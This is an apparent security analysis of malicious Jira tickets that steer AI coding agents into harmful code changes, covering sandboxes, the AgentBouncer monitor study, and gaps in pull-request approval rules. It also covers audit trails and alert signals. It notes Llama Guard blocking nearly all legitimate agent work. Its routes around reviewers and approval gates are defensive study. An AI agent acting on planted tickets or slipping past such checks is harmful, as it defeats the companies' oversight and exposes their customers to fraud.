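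GitHub requires only write access to approve the workflows, so a thief with a developer's account could apparently both request the work and give that approval. The thief gains little from this, since write access is already enough to add a malicious workflow directly, as the criminals did in November 2026.

The Jira Coding Agent also works in a sandbox, which holds a copy of only the selected repository. When a person starts it directly, it can use that person's permissions to create and edit Jira tickets and Confluence pages, but it can't delete them. According to Atlassian, it may make these changes without asking for confirmation each time. A malicious ticket could therefore lead it to alter other tickets before anyone sees any code.

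GitHub Agentic Workflows has the strictest isolation of the three. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the system's designers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent runs in its own container, a closed-off part of the machine with no secrets inside. Separate programs hold the keys for the AI model and GitHub, and pass the agent's requests along. The system stores any changes the agent asks for until the agent exits. Fixed checks then remove requests the team hasn't allowed, limit how many can go through (three pull requests, for example), and strip out secrets and unwanted links.

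These measures would help a lot against a ticket that asks the agent to send out credentials, but hardly at all against the refund ticket, which leads to one ordinary pull request with no secrets or suspicious links.

### Checking each action as it happens

A sandbox's rules are fixed in advance, but a coding agent's tasks vary a lot. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tests a system that checks what the agent's processes do while they run. The system intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It blocks unsafe calls before they take effect, and the agent can carry on with the rest of its task.

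An AI model makes the difficult decisions. It receives the task, the agent's current step and the agent's stated reason for that step, then judges whether a call is necessary and whether it is safe. It should always refuse an unsafe call. If the need for a call is unclear, the model has to be more certain that the call is safe. A preset list and a memory of earlier decisions handle almost all the other decisions, so the model made only about 8 of roughly 28,000 in a typical task.

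Joos and Pradel built 340 attacks from 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files or sending data to an attacker's server. They tried each goal in four ways: through an instruction added to the task, a tool with a hidden function, a malicious script already on the machine, and code in the repository that ran with the tests. During each attack, the agent was fixing a real bug from SWE-bench Verified. They counted an attack as successful if the harmful effect occurred.

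| Defense | Attack success rate | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift, which compares each step with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel, which stops a process after a harmful event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard, applied to each of the agent's steps | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

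Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to an average task, which few companies would notice in a pipeline that runs unattended.

The results carry over only partly to malicious tickets, because Joos and Pradel assume that the user has submitted a legitimate task, and their experiment added the attack to a genuine bug report. Even so, attacks that used the task's text to justify the harmful step worked about twice as often as the others (14.1% compared with 7.1%). If the whole ticket is malicious, the harmful step is the task itself, so the model would have no reason to call it unnecessary and could refuse it only as unsafe.

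Joos and Pradel don't try to stop bad code changes. AgentBouncer would treat loosening the card check in the refund example as a routine edit to a source file. They also note that the tool may miss code that causes harm only in a later automated job, so a company would still need someone to approve the workflows.

### Who may approve the agent's work?

Copilot opens its pull requests as drafts, and a person has to mark them as ready for review and merge them. If the repository requires approvals, the approval of whoever asked Copilot for the work doesn't count, and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Without this rule, a developer could have Copilot write a change and then approve it as if it were somebody else's.

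The rule works only if the repository requires approvals. If it requires none, someone who steals one developer's account could presumably request a change, mark it as ready and merge it alone.

Suppose the payments company requires one approval, and a thief has stolen the account of a developer who can approve changes. If the thief assigns a malicious ticket to Copilot, the rule works as intended and an honest colleague has to approve the result. But, as with GitHub's approval gate for workflows, the thief can instead write the ticket and wait for a colleague to start the work. GitHub then treats the colleague as the requester and doesn't count their approval, so the thief's approval alone meets the requirement.

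The rule fails if an attacker steals two accounts, because they can request the work from one and approve it from the other. Requiring a second approval would force the attacker to steal a third account. A company can also name code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files, and require their approval for any change to those files. If the fraud team owned the card check, two stolen accounts from developers outside that team would not be enough to get a change to it approved.

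An automation rule owned by someone else is a more surprising weakness, because the thief needs only one account and no colleague has to act on the ticket. GitHub bars the automation's creator from approving its pull requests but describes no such limit for the person whose ticket triggered it. So the thief can apparently approve the change, although the lead developer, who wrote the rule but has never seen the ticket, can't. The stolen developer account also has the write access needed to trigger the automation.

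GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but who counts as the author of a Jira agent's pull request depends on the agent and its settings. When the Jira Coding Agent runs in an automation, the author is presumably the session owner. The Claude agent for Jira uses a GitHub service account's token, so that account is probably the author of its pull requests, in which case the rule wouldn't stop any human from approving them.

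| How the agent starts | Whose approval doesn't count | Could the thief approve with the same account? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief assigns the ticket to Copilot | The thief's | No |
| A colleague assigns the thief's ticket to Copilot | The colleague's | Yes |
| The ticket sets off a colleague's Copilot automation | The colleague's | Apparently |
| A Jira rule runs the Jira Coding Agent as the user who triggered it | The thief's | Probably not |
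| A Jira rule runs it as the connection owner or assignee | That person's | Probably |
| A Jira rule starts the Claude agent | The service account's | Probably |

Requiring two approvals would bring an honest reviewer into each of these cases, as long as the thief has only one account. Few teams will want that for every change, but it may be reasonable for changes to payment and login code.

A newer setting could weaken the rule further. Since August 2026, Copilot's separate code review feature has been able to automatically review pull requests written by Copilot cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) describes an option, added in September, to count Copilot's approval towards the required number. GitHub did not explain there whether this applies to code that Copilot wrote. If it does, a thief could request a change, get the one missing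 approval from Copilot and merge it. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files, so a company could allow it for documentation but not for the card check.

### What reviewers look at

Developers often check an agent's work against the ticket. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 63% said they compare the output with the requirements. Only 38% said they rely on automated tests, and 21% on another developer. Checking against the ticket is a good way to catch an agent's mistakes, but if the ticket is malicious, a patch that does what it asked will pass the check.

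Reading the code closely might reveal the problem, but in the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't match the pace of agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about what agents did while running. Of those who said they closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a privileged command, without looking at it closely.

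AI can increase the number of pull requests faster than a company adds reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By the end of the study, in April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

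| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests received a silent approval, meaning a person approved the change without writing anything. That share stayed the same, but there were so many more pull requests that the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before. A silent approval leaves no sign that anyone asked why the change was necessary, although it doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since a good change may need no comment.

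The share of the company's changes that developers later reverted (undid), a sign of obvious mistakes, fell slightly. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. They would be especially poor at revealing a malicious ticket, because developers revert a change when it breaks something or doesn't do what they wanted. The looser card check would work just as the ticket requested, so nobody would have a reason to undo it until the fraud appeared.

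Review at this company thinned out because there was too much code, not because reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. After the company set its target, they took about 20% longer than those other changes to get from the first review to a decision.

Agents' code gets even less review in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest, and people helped review only about 16% of the total. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed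 check.

People on some of these projects may have read the code without leaving a record, or the projects may never have merged the unreviewed changes. The headline figures also overstate the difference between agent and human authors. In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, a person helped review about 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by humans. However, people were the only reviewers for about 6% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 17% of the humans'.

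Developers describe themselves as stricter than this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, and a reviewer who means to be strict may still approve changes too easily after reviewing many in one day.

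They also found that when practitioners judge AI-written code, they put less weight on the author's track record and look instead at the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. Unclear ownership makes 29% of them pause. A malicious ticket from a product manager's stolen account addresses both concerns, because it names a responsible person who knows the subject.

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they can also accept a malicious change that looks plausible. *CyberDual* (2026) found that they often missed planted vulnerabilities that resembled real maintenance, and AI judges missed many of the SWEADV attacks. Before Copilot finishes, CodeQL scans its code and a second AI reviews it. These checks should catch some accidental weaknesses, but CodeQL missed all the malicious patches in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues.

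### Pipelines that merge without human review

Some companies have concluded that routine human review isn't worth the wait. Vercel, which hosts websites, found that people had approved over half of the pull requests in its largest repository without a comment. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel now uses an AI model to read each change and label it high or low risk. The model is meant to label changes to logins, payments, security and infrastructure as high risk, and these need a person's approval. Vercel's agent approves low-risk changes, such as those to styling or documentation.

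Vercel sends any change to more than 100 files, or to files with designated owners, to a person for review regardless of the model's output. It never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It also tracks how often it has to undo changes, and planned to stop the experiment if that rate tripled.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, so the true revert rate is probably below 0.6%. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. The only rollback linked to an incident came from a change that the model had labeled high risk and a person had then approved. This is decent evidence that human review added little for Vercel's routine changes, but not evidence about attacks, since nobody planted malicious changes among the 671.

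The check on first-time contributors does nothing against a stolen employee account. Sorting by content helps more because it depends on what the code changes, and it would probably send the refund patch to a person. But the model labels only 92% of security changes as high risk, so it misses about one in twelve. The rule about designated owners doesn't have this gap, provided that the company has listed the right files.

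Intercom, which makes customer service software, relies more on AI judgment. *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves over 19% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer. Several agents each examine one aspect of a change, such as its logic, safety or quality of description. They do not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. In four weeks, 497 changes written by Claude reached customers without a human reviewer.

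One of Intercom's agents checks whether the code matches the stated intent, and a malicious ticket would pass that check for the same reason it passes a human reviewer's. The refund patch is also short, so the size limit wouldn't stop it. The agents also follow changes through the rest of the code, which offers the best chance of catching it. In a trial on old pull requests, they objected to a one-line wording change because it contradicted a validation rule elsewhere, a conflict human reviewers were unlikely to notice. They might also notice that a looser card check conflicts with another fraud rule, if that rule is in the company's code.

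Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and undo it if something goes wrong. Code there reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after merging. That speed helps when a change causes errors, because the engineer sees them while the work is still fresh. But a fraudulent refund to a different card would cause no error, and the engineer would see a new feature working.

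## What do audit trails show, and what do they miss?

The payments company will probably discover the malicious refund ticket late, after a run of fraudulent refunds or when the product manager sees a finished ticket they don't recognize. It then has to find out what else the thief did with the product manager's account. The evidence is spread across Jira, Atlassian's administration pages and GitHub, and some of it expires within days.

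### What each record holds

| Record | Contents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket history | Changes to a ticket's fields | As long as the ticket exists |
| Jira automation log | Each run of a rule, with its steps | 90 days |
| Jira site log | Changes to permissions, workflows and other settings, and ticket deletions | A period the administrator chooses |
| Atlassian organization log | Who did what, when, and from which IP address | Up to a year, on some plans |
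| Copilot session log | The agent's reasoning and the tools it used | The life of the account |
| GitHub audit log | Actions by people and agents | 180 days, but 7 days for Git events such as pushes |
| Commits and pull requests | The code change, its author and its reviews | As long as the repository exists |

The "Audit log" page in Jira's settings covers configuration changes, according to Atlassian's *Audit activities in Jira*, but doesn't show when tickets are created or edited. It does list deleted tickets, with each ticket's number and the person who deleted it. Companies on Jira's free plan don't get this log.

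The organization log is better for tracing a thief, but what it contains depends on what the company pays for. Without an Enterprise plan or Guard, Atlassian's security subscription, it stores nothing, and Atlassian's *View audit log activities* warns that upgrading later doesn't recover earlier events. Even the cheaper version of Guard leaves out what ordinary users do in Jira. For that, a company needs Guard Premium or Cloud Enterprise, according to Atlassian's *What activities does the audit log include?*

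Atlassian's *Audit log activities database* lists creating, viewing and deleting a ticket among the logged activities, but not editing, labelling or moving one. A newer Japanese edition, *監査ログ アクティビティ データベース*, describes the list as incomplete, so the log may record other activities. Atlassian's *In-app data settings* describes a setting that lets administrators stop the log from storing ticket identifiers. The log would then show that the product manager's account had viewed a ticket, but not which one.

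Jira keeps its automation log for a shorter time, 90 days, after which the entries can't be recovered, according to Atlassian's *What is an automation audit log?* Atlassian staff said on the company's forum in 2023 that administrators couldn't export this log. Administrators can export the site and organization logs, within limits. A site log export includes only the newest 100,000 events, and Atlassian's *Export audit log* says one file from the organization log can include up to 10,000 activities from the past 180 days. Programs can also fetch entries from both logs.

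Owners of any GitHub organization can search its audit log, but only GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers can retrieve the log with a program, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. The log's category for issues covers only deletions, so a team that uses GitHub Issues as its tracker can't use the log to find tickets that a thief edited. GitHub suggests webhooks as an alternative, which automatically send messages to the company's own server when something happens, but they would have to be set up before the theft.

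Copilot's session logs are harder for a thief to destroy. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* states that people can archive a cloud agent's session but not delete it. GitHub keeps these logs for the life of the account, according to the Microsoft blog post *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025).

### Nine days in the product manager's account

Suppose the company learns that a thief had the product manager's Jira session for nine days. The company's Jira rule starts Copilot on "ready" tickets. The company has Guard Premium and GitHub Enterprise Cloud, so it has better records than most. The product manager kept working throughout, so the account's activity mixes legitimate work with the thief's.

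1. **Find the thief's network.** The investigators filter the organization log by the product manager's account and look for an unfamiliar IP address. The entries from that address also show which tickets the thief read, and any passwords in those tickets now need replacing. The account name leads to the next step.

2. **Find the tickets.** Jira's search function updatedBy returns every ticket that an account created, edited or commented on within a range of dates, as a reply to Joshi's *updatedBy query results do show the user in the issue history* (2024) explains. Suppose it returns 60 tickets. The investigators open each ticket's history and ask the product manager about every change, including labels and status moves. The product manager disowns changes on seven tickets. Deleted tickets won't appear in the search, so the investigators look for those in the site log. They now have a list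 of ticket numbers.

3. **Find the agent runs.** Copilot's activity appears in a panel on the Jira ticket, with a link to the session on GitHub. Five of the seven tickets have one. The investigators have to follow every link on a ticket, because each new mention of Copilot in a comment starts another session and another pull request, according to GitHub. They also compare the times of the thief's changes with the automation log, in case a run left no link. Each session has its own identifier.

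4. **Find the pull requests.** GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a field, agent_session_id, that connects an agent's actions to its session. One such action is opening a pull request. The ticket number offers a second route, since GitHub instructs Copilot to put it in the pull request's title and branch name. The ticket link and captured Jira context in the pull request confirm the match. The five sessions turn out to have produced four pull requests, and the fifth session failed.

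5. **Find the merged changes.** Two of the four pull requests were merged. Every commit (saved change) by Copilot has a link to its session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. The investigators can therefore also work backward, by taking each Copilot commit from the nine days and checking which ticket led to it. This could catch a ticket they missed. A commit has a unique identifier, which they need for the last step.

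6. **Find the releases.** Git can list the releases that contain a particular commit, provided that the company tags each release in the repository. Otherwise, the investigators need build records that name the commit each release came from. If developers copied the change to an older version of the product, the copy has a different identifier, and the investigators have to search for the code itself. Here, one of the two merged changes has reached customers.

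The two unmerged pull requests still need attention, because their automated tests may have run and leaked secrets. The agents may also have filed tickets, and investigators must return to the third step for each one. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), GitHub Agentic Workflows makes such tickets easier to trace by adding a footer that links to the run that created them.

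GitHub deletes its log of Git events after seven days, so after nine days the pushes from the thief's first two days are gone. Exports of these events also leave out merges made in a web browser. The pull requests still show who merged what, but the company may have little evidence of a branch that someone pushed and then deleted.

### Where the chain breaks

Jira's history attributes all 60 tickets to the product manager. Investigators can separate the thief's changes from the honest ones only by IP address and the product manager's memory, and the address doesn't help if the thief worked through malware on the product manager's own computer. Memory is least reliable for small edits. Few people could say whether they added one sentence to a colleague's ticket last Tuesday, though most would notice a whole ticket they hadn't written. The search also has a small gap because it counts only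 the last edit of a comment. It might miss a ticket if the thief changed a colleague's comment and the colleague later corrected it.

GitHub lists the person who assigned Copilot a task as a co-author of its commits. When a Jira rule assigns the task, the co-author is presumably the person whose GitHub connection the rule uses, such as the lead developer. GitHub's records would then suggest that the lead developer had asked for the looser card check, and a search of GitHub for the product manager would probably find nothing. An investigator who started with the code could easily suspect the wrong person, so the ticket number in the pull request is very important.

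That number may be missing, because GitHub instructs Copilot to add it and a model can fail to follow an instruction. The thief might also use the ticket to tell Copilot to leave it out. The session identifier in the audit log is safer evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

An attacker with a stolen account could restore a ticket's original wording after the agent has read it. In Jira, the history would contain both edits, and the context in the pull request would preserve what Copilot received. GitHub Issues offers less protection because an attacker can delete the record of an edit, as Adnan Khan did, and GitHub's audit log doesn't cover edits to issues. The best remaining evidence would be the agent's prompt, if the company has kept it.

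If three programs use one service account, the log shows the same name for all of them. Giving each program its own token helps, because GitHub lets owners search the audit log for everything a particular token did. IP addresses can also help. Snowflake used them to rule out other intruders after Wiz took its Jira token. But they don't help if someone who steals a token works from the same cloud provider as the company's own programs.

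A developer may give a malicious ticket to Copilot's command-line tool, which runs on the developer's own computer, instead of the cloud agent. By default, only that developer can see the session, and GitHub says that allowing sessions to sync to its servers doesn't give administrators access to them. The developer can also delete sessions.

GitHub has closed part of this gap for some large customers. Since July 2026, companies that create and manage all their employees' GitHub accounts have been able to collect prompts, responses and tool calls from every version of Copilot, including the one on developers' computers. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes sending this data continuously to a SIEM, a system that gathers logs from many sources for a security team to search together. A company that hasn't set up streaming can request only the last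 48 hours of data. GitHub also trims any entry larger than one megabyte.

No single identifier links the thief's login to the customer's release. The investigators had to move from an account name to a ticket number, then to a session, a commit and a release, and different people usually control each of these records. A Jira administrator may have no access to GitHub's audit log, and a GitHub owner may never have seen a Jira automation log. The company could copy all the logs into a SIEM, but it has to do so in advance because it can't count on its suppliers to fill the gaps afterward. According to a request in Atlassian's public tracker, Atlassian doesn't publish how long it keeps its internal logs, and customers who ask for old entries are surprised to learn they no longer exist.

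### Stopping work that is already under way

A complete investigation can take days, but the company has to limit the damage in the first hour. To do that, it needs a list of what is running now, which is much shorter than a list of everything the attacker touched.

Once the company has shut the thief out of the account, it should look for agents that are still running. On GitHub, enterprise administrators can see all agent sessions from the last 24 hours and filter them by state, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* and *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025). Stopping a session doesn't remove commits that Copilot has already pushed, so somebody also has to block the pull request.

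Switching off the Jira rule prevents further runs. If the stolen account could write rules, the administrator should also look for new ones. Atlassian's *Audit the run logs of automation flows* explains that Jira can filter rules by owner, which makes this fairly easy. The company may also want to delay its next release until it has checked every agent-written change from the period. This holds up legitimate work, but usually for less time than recalling a release would.

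Deleting a malicious ticket in Jira permanently removes it, along with the history that investigators need. To keep agents from picking the ticket up again, it is better to remove the label that triggers them, move the ticket to a status that starts no automation, and restrict who can edit it.

### Which signals could raise an alarm in time?

Since text filters miss many malicious tickets, the way the account behaves may be more revealing. These signals use information that the company mostly has already:

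| Signal | Where it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A login from a new device or network, followed by a ticket that starts an agent | Identity provider, organization log and ticket | A new laptop or a business trip |
| A request for a project or repository the person has never worked on | Ticket history | A new role, or cover for a colleague |
| A new API token soon after an unfamiliar login | Organization log | A developer setting up a script |
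| An edit to an approved ticket just before an agent starts | Ticket history | A late correction |
| Several agent runs outside the person's usual hours | Automation log and GitHub audit log | A deadline |

None of these is suspicious enough alone, but combining them reduces false alarms. Suppose 300 Jira users each log in from an unfamiliar device or network once a month. An alert on every such login would go off 3,600 times a year. If one in 20 of these logins is followed within an hour by a ticket that starts an agent, an alert on the combination would go off only 180 times. Checking those alerts at five minutes each would take 15 hours, compared with 250 hours for false alarms from the o4-mini text filter in the earlier example. A phone call to the account's owner would settle most cases.

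These rates are invented, so a company should measure its own by running the rule on a few months of old logs before relying on it. This test would show how many false alarms to expect, but not how many thieves the rule would catch. A thief who uses the victim's computer produces no unfamiliar login, and one who has read the product manager's old tickets will know which projects to stay within. The refund ticket was in the right project from the start.

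There is little evidence that such alerts work. GitHub's specification for Agentic Workflows recommends anomaly detection and monitoring for agent output that, like the refund patch, looks legitimate but doesn't suit the situation. The recommendation doesn't show that these measures work. The filter experiments by Przymus, Trad, Chen and their colleagues measured alarms about the text of tickets and patches, not about logins or an account's past behavior.

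In the Cloudflare break-in, staff disabled the stolen service account 35 minutes after an alert about an unusual change to permissions, but the intruder had been in Jira for eight days by then. An alert on ticket filing would be harder to get right, because employees file tickets every day.

Thirty-five minutes is a good response time for a human team, but a coding agent can do a lot in that time. Symphony can pick up a new ticket within seconds, and GitHub suggests that people using Copilot in Jira refresh the page if no confirmation appears within a minute. Atlassian advertises that its customers can complete routine security fixes in minutes when a rule starts the agent. New entries can take a few minutes to appear in the organization log, so an agent could open its pull request before the company's alert system has received the login data it needs.

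How much a slow alert matters depends on the harm. If the ticket makes the agent leak a secret while it runs, an alert ten minutes later may be too late to do anything but replace the secret. If the harm is in the code, the company can stop it until the code is merged and released. That may take hours or days when a person reviews every change, so a slow alert is still useful. When AI approves changes automatically, as at Intercom, the company may have only minutes.

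A company can give its alerts more time by adding a delay to the Jira automation rule, so that it waits, for example, 15 minutes before starting Copilot. During the wait, recent events would reach the organization log, and the alert system could compare the ticket with recent logins. If something looked wrong, a member of the security team could switch off the rule or call the ticket's author. Few people would notice a 15-minute wait on a ticket that had been in the backlog for a week, though it would be a nuisance for urgent fixes. The delay helps only if the company has connected its logs and someone is available to answer the alert, including at night, when a thief in another time zone may be working.
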